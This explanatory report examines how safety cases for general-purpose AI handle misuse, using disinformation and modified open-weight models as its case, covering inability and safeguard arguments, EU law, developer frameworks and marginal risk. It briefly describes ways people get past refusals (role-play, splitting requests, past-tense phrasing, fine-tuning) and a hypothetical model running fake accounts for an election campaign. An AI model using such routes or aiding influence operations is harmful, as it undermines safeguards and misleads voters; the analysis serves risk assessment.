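# Assessing unforeseen misuse of general-purpose AI in safety cases: disinformation and modified open-weight models

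## What a safety case is, and why general-purpose models strain it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the argument, reviewers look for flaws in it, and a decision-maker, often a regulator or board of directors, relies on it when deciding whether the system may go into service. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in the United Kingdom to the nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers and healthcare adopted them later. Since 2024, AI developers and governments have been trying to adapt safety cases to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, including ones their developers did not plan for.

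Safety cases fit general-purpose models least well for misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, whether or not the developer foresaw that use. Unlike a safety case for a reactor, which mostly has to account for equipment failures and operator error, a misuse case has to account for people who want to cause harm and for a product with no single intended purpose.

### The parts of a safety case

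*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives form the top claim, the arguments are sub-claims that together imply it, the evidence is the test results and records that support each sub-claim, and the scope is the operating setting within which all of this holds.

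A much simplified case for a nuclear power station shows how the parts fit together. The top claim is that the station's risk of killing someone is acceptably low. In Britain, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The top claim rests on sub-claims, for instance that the reactor shuts itself down when coolant stops flowing, and that the containment building holds in whatever escapes from the core. Evidence for the shutdown claim might include test records and a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. The stated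 setting specifies the reactor design, the fuel, the maximum power and the maintenance schedule. An operator who wants to use a different fuel must redo the argument for the new setting.

Safety cases grew out of criticism, after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, that following design rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the company has argued convincingly that it is safe. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

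The same paper sketches a safety case for a hypothetical AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine its output). Anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI system flags suspected abuse to staff. The top claim is that the model's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million. The sub-claims are that the model lacks each of a list of dangerous abilities. The evidence consists of test results, expert judgement about the level at which each ability becomes dangerous, and a report from outsiders who tried to break the model. The case allows for a year's improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for some further training. Beyond that margin the case expires, and the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration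 and do not vouch for its soundness.

Safety engineers have complained that AI developers use the term "safety case" without much of the method it refers to. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases so far come at the end of development and amount to a statement that testers found nothing alarming. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and that test flights without a crash are one piece of evidence among many. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to start the case before training and revise it after release, so the two camps are closer on paper than the complaint suggests. The complaint still matters for misuse, because some of the strongest measures, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, can only be taken early in development.

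### Two arguments against misuse

A developer can argue in two ways that misuse risk is low. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, so the risk is low whoever uses it. In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model can do it but claims that refusals, filters, account bans and similar measures keep the risk low. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use both in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for very capable future AI. They turn to safeguards once the inability argument fails.

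Their inability argument starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. The developer uses this to derive a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly help such a person compared with the tools they already have. Testers usually cannot test the harm directly, for example by checking whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a biological weapon. They use proxy tasks instead, such as whether the model can help someone pass an examination on making a pathogen. A low score counts as evidence of inability.

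A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to draw that ability out. A model can also fail because nobody prompted it well, or because its safety training made it refuse. Shah and colleagues therefore want developers to test versions of the model without safeguards that suppress its abilities, and to put in effort comparable to a motivated attacker's. They cite an experiment in which giving a model software tools and having it reason step by step raised its performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times. They acknowledge that how much effort is enough remains an open question.

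For the safeguard argument, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors traffic for people trying to get round the refusals, limits the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, and protects the model's files from theft. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, then looks for a false assumption in the case, such as that a filter catches every attempt to learn a particular step in making a biological weapon. The red team gets advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might spend. The result is a measure of how hard the dangerous ability is to reach. Shah and colleagues leave the step of converting that difficulty into a level of risk to future research. Quantitative models of uplift, the increase in expected harm that an AI model causes, are attempts at this step.

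As models improve, safety cases rely more on safeguards, as Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts.

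### When the product has no single use

A nuclear operator can describe the setting its safety case covers because the operator builds that setting. A safety case for a chatbot would have to cover anyone with an account using it for any purpose they think of.

Buhl and colleagues identify this open-endedness as a particular difficulty. They reason that a safety case holds only within its scope, which has to be broad for general-purpose models because developers release them widely for open-ended use. A broad scope includes more risk scenarios than anyone could examine one by one, and nobody yet understands these models well enough to predict their behavior from their inner workings. The paper suggests that developers could narrow the scope by writing separate cases for particular applications, or that risk assessment and safeguards may improve until a broad case becomes defensible. A narrower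 case is worth little unless the developer can keep use within its scope, for example by restricting people to customer service if the case covers only that.

Hazards are also hard to list for general-purpose AI. In a hazard and operability study, a standard technique, analysts establish what each part of a process should do, then use a set of guidewords to consider deviations such as no flow, more pressure or less cooling. The list is finite because the plant has a finite number of pipes, each with an intended behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues judge that general-purpose AI strains such methods, which engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems. Misuse may involve no deviation from intended behaviour. For example, a model can write a clear, friendly email, exactly as its developer intended, for a user who is committing fraud.

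Published catalogues of AI risks help to reduce blind spots, but they can seem more complete than they are, and databases of past incidents over-represent those that drew public attention. Under product-safety standards, makers should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but most AI organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has identified, and that relying on one may create false confidence.

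Part of this objection doesn't apply to an inability argument. If a model can't provide useful information about growing pathogens, every scheme that depends on getting that information from the model fails, including schemes the safety team never imagined. The developer has to list abilities, which takes less work than listing uses. But this works only where the harm depends on an ability that is rare and can be separated from the abilities customers pay for.

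Users also adapt to a model's safeguards. People have got past refusals by asking the model to play a character, or by splitting a forbidden request into many innocent ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a finding that putting a harmful request into the past tense could be enough. A refusal rate measured before release therefore covers only the attacks known at the time, and it becomes outdated as users find new ones. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers track the real rate after release and reopen the safety case when someone finds a new way past refusals, which requires developers to be able to see what users are doing.

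### Closed models, open-weight models and fine-tuning

Many developers can see how people use their models because they keep the models on their own computers. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Some companies offer only an app, while others let outsiders connect their own software to the model or even adjust it under supervision. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. It is not necessarily open source, since its developer may keep the training data and code private.

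People usually change a downloaded model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training and can alter behaviour a great deal. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking, and this freedom is a large part of the case for open release, especially for groups that could never afford to train a model themselves. Fine-tuning also removes safeguards. Shah and colleagues cite research showing that it easily strips out refusals, and that even harmless-looking training data can weaken them. A hospital that adapts a model for its own records might therefore damage the model's refusals without meaning to.

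A developer that publishes a model's weights loses several controls over its use. It cannot monitor what people type into copies on their own machines. It also cannot ban users, check their identities or limit their use, because they do not need an account. The operator of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason to keep the old one. The developer cannot recall the published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved.

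Releasing a model's weights openly severely weakens its safety case. Shah and colleagues count protecting the weights among their safeguards because whoever has the weights can bypass many of the others. An open release makes the weights available to anyone. The safeguard argument can then rest only on what the developer built into the weights, which fine-tuning can change. The stated setting, already vague for a closed model, must also include copies that other people have modified and perhaps republished, most of which do not exist when the developer signs the case.

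### Why disinformation is a hard case

Disinformation is false or misleading information spread by people who know it is false, while misinformation is spread by people who believe it. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion or behaviour, and its content may be true or false.

Neither of the two arguments against misuse fits this subject well. A propagandist needs a language model to do ordinary writing, such as a plausible paragraph in the right tone for a particular audience, and current models clearly can. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, text from AI systems shifts people's beliefs at least as effectively as text from non-expert humans. A developer could not remove this ability without also removing the ability to write the cover letters and marketing copy that customers want, so the developer cannot make the kind of inability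 argument that might work for pathogens.

Safeguards against disinformation have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is often impossible from the text alone. For example, three sentences complaining about a two-hour queue at a polling station are ordinary speech if they come from a voter who stood in it, and a novelist may want them for a character. They are disinformation if someone posts them under forty invented names in a district that had no queue. If the queue was real but the forty accounts belong to a contractor for a foreign government, the sentences are part of an influence operation, even though the complaint is true. A filter that reads only the sentences cannot tell these cases apart, because they differ in how the text is used after it leaves the model. The operator of a closed model may at least notice one customer asking for forty versions, but no outside operator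 sees the requests when the contractor runs a copy on its own computer. Researchers also disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and tight restrictions would make models less useful for teaching.

The top claim is also hard to state for disinformation. Buhl and colleagues include serious disruption of the social and political order in their definition of catastrophe, but the limit in their sample case is set in deaths, and there is no obvious equivalent for a false story about an election. This doesn't mean the risk is high. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that manipulation with AI is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better there than human writing. A developer who believes the risk is small may have to argue that the writing contributes little to a campaign's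 success, and most of the evidence for that lies outside the model.

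## Deciding which misuses the case must cover

A developer that cannot list every use of its model still has to decide which misuses the safety case will examine, because testers need tasks to run and reviewers need claims they can check. This decision also determines which misuses go unexamined. For example, a case about biological weapons and cyberattacks can be sound at every step without addressing disinformation.

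### Three places to start

An analyst can start from past uses of AI models, the model's abilities, or the people who might want to cause harm. The starting point considerably affects whether the analyst foresees, before release, that the contractor with the forty accounts might complain about a polling-station queue that never existed.

An analyst who starts from known uses finds the contractor only if a social media company or an AI developer has caught someone doing much the same and published an account of it. Each known use proves that somebody had the motive and the means, so a sceptical colleague can't dismiss it as speculation. But a list of known uses includes only the campaigns that somebody caught, and those campaigns used older models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, treats past deployments as an important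 source on existing risks, but adds that a new kind of risk may need strong safeguards before anyone has suffered the harm.

Starting from a model's capabilities lets the analyst anticipate new misuses. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted for the European Commission by independent experts led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, lists fourteen capabilities to consider, including persuasion and deception, long-range planning, and the use of tools such as a web browser. By combining these, the analyst can identify a campaign that may not be in any incident database, in which a model opens forty accounts itself, uses each of them to chat about football for six months, and then posts complaints from them on election day.

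This approach is weak because a search for dangerous abilities flags either every model that can write or none. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object that sorting risks by capability leaves out slow harms to society, such as the decay of democratic norms. Their first draft, in November 2024, defined malicious-use risks by capability. After workshops with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, they widened the scope to include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

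An analyst who starts from actors asks who would want to deceive voters and what each of them would have to do. A contractor hired for a campaign, for example, must study the district, write the posts, open accounts that survive the platform's checks, get real people to read the posts, and avoid being traced to the client. A language model helps a lot with the writing, somewhat with the research, and perhaps not at all with attracting readers. This approach shows more clearly than any other where in a campaign the model matters. It also identifies people with no interest in politics, such as someone who wants a share price to fall. It tends to miss people who become actors because the model has made campaigns cheaper. For example, a threat model based on past propagandists would not include a landlord in a planning dispute, because he would never have hired forty writers.

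The starting points work better together. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) identifies risks by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For disinformation, most of the effort should go into analysing the actor, because a list of abilities shows little more than that the model can write, and a list of past cases includes only those that platforms detected. For pathogens, the focus should be on the ability, since few people have the knowledge and the model might supply it.

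### What European law asks providers to foresee

Product-safety law traditionally sets scope by what the maker says the product is for, and the EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. Article 3 defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material all count as evidence of that purpose, so a company cannot advertise a use and then exclude it in the manual. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The legal term includes honest mistakes, which safety teams don't usually call misuse, and excludes malicious use that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

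Both terms apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and they matter most for the systems the Act classes as high-risk. Teichmann explains in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act's controls require providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art. Most of those duties do not apply yet. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

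A chatbot fits this scheme badly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, noted that some providers were already trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies. An article of the same title at CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers from using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications. An employer who did so anyway would have changed the intended purpose, and might take on a provider's legal duties without realising it. A ban on election propaganda would likewise put the forty complaints outside a chatbot's intended purpose, but they would still be foreseeable. A safety case that relied on the ban alone would assume that the contractor obeys the terms of service.

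The Act applies a different test to the models underneath these products. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Its chairs call it a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced at *AI Act Documents*. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

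The chapter, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also compile their own list of other candidate risks, drawing on incidents, near misses, data from models already in use, and warnings from regulators. They must consider a set of examples that includes risks to democratic processes and from false content. They then check whether each candidate has the features of a systemic risk and write scenarios for those that do.

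Harmful manipulation is on the fixed list, so a provider cannot argue at that checking step that disinformation meeting the list's definition is out of scope. Otherwise a provider might have done so, because older and smaller models can write forty complaints and the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced ones. The definition covers only strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so a false queue in one district may be too small to qualify.

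In the chapter's glossary, the "model" that a provider assesses generally includes versions of its most advanced model with few or no safeguards. This matters for anyone assessing open-weight models because it means a provider can't limit the assessment to the safeguarded version that most customers see.

### How developers treat persuasion

Companies disagree on whether persuasion belongs in scope. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks.

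OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of its own until April 2025. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework that it published that month, the company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
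- The outcome is new, in that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost, or with that actor's means, using tools such as those of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit its Preparedness Framework, citing the framework's definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems need societal solutions, such as technical standards for recording where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

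The forty complaints would probably fail those criteria too. One could describe a causal path, and a campaign that costs a hundredth of what it did in 2021 might count as new. But a distorted local election causes no deaths and no damage on that scale, and officials can publish the real queue times the same afternoon. The exclusion follows from the criteria, so anyone who disagrees with it has to argue that the criteria measure the wrong harms.

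A LessWrong commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, which cover risks that need more study before the company can track them. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, separately complained that the new version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

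OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet the requirements of the EU Code and a Californian statute. The framework brought persuasion back as part of harmful manipulation, one of its four risk categories, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory. It sets graded risk tiers for the other three categories but not for this one, and argues that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing the model beforehand.

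That is a reasonable position for a closed model. But if a developer leaves manipulation out of its tests because it expects monitoring to catch it, and then publishes the weights, neither testing nor monitoring covers the risk.

The Preparedness Framework may change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it, after the company's Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

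Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a category for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A representative told Axios, for *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), that the company had built a new set of evaluations for it. The category remains in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. Google says it chose its risk areas because early research suggested that severe harm was most likely to arise there. It calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, reasoning that the harm would develop fairly slowly and that society has ways to defend itself.

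Google's threshold is a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model". This describes a chatbot that persuades its user. The people who read the forty complaints never interact with the model; they see short posts that they think neighbours wrote. A model could stay far below Google's threshold and still write all the text for an influence operation. OpenAI's governance framework mentions influence operations but has no test for them, and Google's tests are aimed mainly at persuasion in conversation. A reviewer who sees "manipulation" in the scope of a safety case should ask whether the developer means influence operations or persuasion in conversation.

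The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, have covered persuasion from the start. Their framework uses "red lines" for intolerable levels of risk and "yellow lines" for early warnings. In its 2025 report, the laboratory applied both to seven areas, including persuasion and manipulation. In version 1.5 of that report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assessed five areas, again including persuasion and manipulation. Version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, also sets red lines for persuasion. A developer using this approach must describe a level of persuasion that would be intolerable, which OpenAI has not yet tried to do in its own tiers.

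### Testing one task in place of many

Even a well-defined scope contains more misuses than a team can test. To reduce the work, the team can pick a representative task, a harmful task so easy, or so close to harmless use, that if safeguards block it, they should also block the rest of its class.

The "easy" version suits an inability argument, because a model that can't do the simplest step towards a weapon can't do the harder ones. OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its governance framework, where some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, although a high score does not prove that it has. The version for safeguards starts from the request that looks most innocent, because a filter that catches it ought to catch the blatant requests too.

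Disinformation needs the safeguard version, since every current model can do the easy tasks. A team might choose a request for forty versions of a complaint about a two-hour queue at a polling station, each in a different voice, with no mention of fake accounts. If the service blocks that request, it should also block one that openly asks for complaints from forty fake voters.

The inference from blocking the representative task to blocking the whole class holds only if all the misuses in the class lie on a single scale, from easy to hard to block, with the representative task at the hard end. A team can test this by having people who had no part in choosing that task write new misuses from the same class, then running them against the same safeguards. If any of them gets through while the representative task stays blocked, the inference fails.

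If the safeguard blocks every task in the set, the size of the set limits how much the team can conclude. When *n* randomly drawn tasks are all blocked, the team can be 95% confident that the true share that would get through is below roughly 3/*n*, which is about 5% for 60 tasks and 1% for 300. This assumes that misusers also draw their requests at random, but in practice they keep trying until they find requests that get through, and then share them with each other.

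The polling-station task fails this test in at least two ways. The filter may have reacted to the subject, in which case it will let through forty complaints about a vaccine or a bank. More seriously, the contractor can ask for one complaint at a time from several accounts, which is harder to detect than a single request for forty versions because no filter can distinguish those requests from a real voter's.

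A developer in this position must choose a different kind of representative task, such as a pattern of linked accounts that its monitoring should notice. This is possible only for a closed model. For an open-weight model, the developer can test whether refusals carry over from one task to others, but fine-tuning may change whether they do, so the result holds only for the version tested. The developer may also be tempted to train the model on the representative task itself. A model that has learned to refuse that one request will pass the test even if it complies with the others, which is a good reason to keep the choice of task from the people who train the model.

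### What nobody thought of

Some misuses will escape every method, so the safety case should include a stated remainder, a part that records what the argument does not cover. It lists the misuses that the team considered and left out, with the reason for each, and the areas that the team searched only lightly, such as languages that none of its members read. It should also name the events that would lead the team to reopen the case. OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its governance framework. When it accepts a risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

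Before the search begins, the team also needs to set a rule for when to stop, so that the search isn't cut short to meet a launch date. The rule should depend only on ideas that would change the case, because someone can always think of another variant of the polling-station story. For example, the team might stop once two rounds in a row, run by people with different backgrounds, have produced no scenario that calls for a new claim, test or safeguard.

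A method ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many misuse scenarios have been missed. Two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 40 scenarios and the other 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team has found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the scenarios, the total is 30 divided by 0.6, which is 50. Together the teams have found 46 different scenarios, so about four are missing. The estimate depends on the teams being independent. Two groups of safety researchers who have read the same papers will overlap heavily and conclude that almost nothing is missing, so at least one team should come from another field, such as former campaign staff or platform moderators for disinformation.

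Once a closed model is in service, its developer can look for unplanned uses in people's conversations with it. Analysts remove personal details from a sample of conversations, group the conversations by purpose, and compare the groups with the uses listed in the scope of the case. A group that matches none of them is an unplanned use. Most unplanned uses will be harmless, but they are still worth knowing about because a filter designed without them in mind may block them. Under the Code of Practice, signatories use information from models in service to search for further risks. The developer of an open-weight model can see only how people use its own service, if it runs one, and people with something to hide have a reason to avoid that service.

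A sceptic may object that no list of misuses, however long, can ever be complete. The LessWrong commentary, discussing AI systems that might copy themselves, calls it "doomed" to defend only against moves that one can describe in detail. The usual reply is the inability argument, which sets limits on a model's abilities instead of its uses. Google sets its thresholds this way by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defining the threshold as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

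The reply covers only paths that need at least the minimum abilities, and that minimum comes from the paths Google foresaw. Someone may find an unforeseen path that needs less. This is unlikely for a biological weapon, because the laboratory work is hard by any route. For disinformation, every useful model meets the minimum, so the developer has to argue that its model adds little to what the contractor could already do. To argue that, it must first establish what the contractor could do without the model.

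## Choosing a baseline and a limit for acceptable risk

Whether a release looks dangerous depends on what the developer compares it with. Suppose the contractor with the forty accounts once paid writers £400 for the complaints about the polling-station queue. The best existing open-weight model does the job for £5, and a new one would do it for £4. The new model cuts the cost by 99% compared with a world without AI, but by only £1 compared with the older open-weight model. The best closed model might do the job for £3, so the new release seems to add nothing by that comparison, although the closed model's operator might notice the order and ban the account.

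Real test results can be just as ambiguous. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical know-how and troubleshooting for biological work. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Compared with either baseline, the release added little. But the best models in the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which is worrying if the baseline is an amateur with no AI.

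Two models with equal test scores can pose different risks when only one has working safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.AI. Even so, a comparison with a closed model has to include the closed model's safeguards.

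### The marginal risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that debates about open-weight models go wrong because people leave the comparison unstated. One researcher shows that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, another replies that the information is on the internet anyway, and both are right. The paper's remedy is an analysis in six steps, which would run as follows for the forty complaints:

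1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, a contractor with a small budget plants false complaints about one polling station.
2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. The contractor could hire writers or use a closed chatbot.
3. Establish the existing defences. Platforms remove linked accounts, and officials can publish the real queue times.
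4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk beyond this. If the platform catches fake accounts by how they behave, it will catch them whoever wrote the posts.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to anything new, for example with stricter checks on new accounts.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as that writing remains a small part of a campaign's cost.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open-weight models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong. In their own analysis of two kinds of misuse, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, where defenders use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune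 an open-weight image model to depict a particular victim and nobody can withdraw the models.

The judgement about software flaws is out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated such searches with open-weight models, and they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. They succeeded for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Because researchers made the attacks, they are evidence of ability and not of actual misuse, but they undercut the assumption. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs a date, and a reviewer can use the assumptions in the sixth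 step to decide when to reopen it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only misuses somebody has already thought of and gives no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks. They therefore don't offer it as a complete basis for deciding whether to publish a model.

### Small increases that add up

Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but they reject it as the only test. They warn that total risk could grow exponentially if every developer may add a little to the risk from models already available. They single out open-weight releases, calling it a "slippery slope" to judge each one against the developer's previous release.

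The added risk compounds like interest. If a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and five releases in a row each add exactly that, the total risk rises by about 61%.

| Release | Risk afterwards (start = 100) | Increase on the previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
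| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Five releases that each raise the existing risk by 10% would all pass, but together they would raise it by 61%. Each release could come from a different developer, who could truthfully report only a 10% increase over the risk from models already available.

Small increases in risk are also easy to miss. Suppose a test's pass rate is used as a proxy for risk, and the model already available passes 50 of 100 tasks. A 10% increase takes the next model to 55. Two equally able models could easily differ by more than that through chance, so the developer could honestly report no significant increase. After five such releases, the model would pass about 80 tasks, which is clearly more than the original 50.

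A defender of marginal risk can reply that refusing the fifth release does not undo the first four. If the contractor already has a free model that writes the complaints for £5, withholding a new one that writes them for £4 only denies the contractor a saving of £1. This argument is correct about the effect of a single decision, but it works less well as a rule for a whole industry, because each release makes the next one look harmless.

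Another reply is that defences improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, includes both the warning, which it calls the "boiling frog" scenario, and this reply. In the example, if better defences cut the risk by 9% after each release, the total stays almost unchanged, since 110 less 9% is 100.1. The developer would have to show that defences had improved that much. In disinformation, the improvement would have to come mostly from platforms and election officials, whose budgets the developer does not control.

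One remedy is to fix the date of the baseline. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does something like this with a test of whether people could have achieved the same harm using tools such as those of 2021. A fixed date keeps the baseline from rising, but the comparison gradually stops reflecting what an attacker can really do. Every current model would fail the test because it makes the forty complaints far easier to produce than they were in 2021, even if removing that model would not hinder any propagandist.

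A limit on total risk avoids that problem. With a limit of 25% above the starting level, the third release in the table would fail. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* likewise says that marginal risk analysis requires a stable threshold for tolerable risk. British nuclear regulators can apply such limits because each plant has its own risk of killing someone. For open-weight models, the total risk comes from many developers in several countries, and no authority assigns each a share. The developer of the third model could fairly complain that the first two had used up most of the allowed increase. There is also no agreed unit for setting a limit on disinformation risk.

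Until those problems are solved, a developer can at least report how much risk the release adds beyond the best model available that day, and how much the total risk has risen since a fixed date. The safety case can also set a threshold for the total rise at which outside reviewers take over the decision, however small the latest increase. The total could still rise, but someone would have to accept the increase openly.

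### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How quickly the baseline moves depends partly on how soon open-weight models reach the level of closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open-weight one on 3 December 2026, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Part of the lag is time since release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it.

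Other measurements of general ability give somewhat longer gaps. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This may be because developers of open-weight models train more closely to the public tests. If so, a safety case that relies on public scores will overstate the ability of existing open-weight models and therefore understate how much the new release adds.

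Open-weight models are further behind the frontier in cyber offence. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026, bases that figure on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 separate tasks and on a set of simulated networks, where they had to carry out an attack from start to finish. The gap was larger on the networks, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

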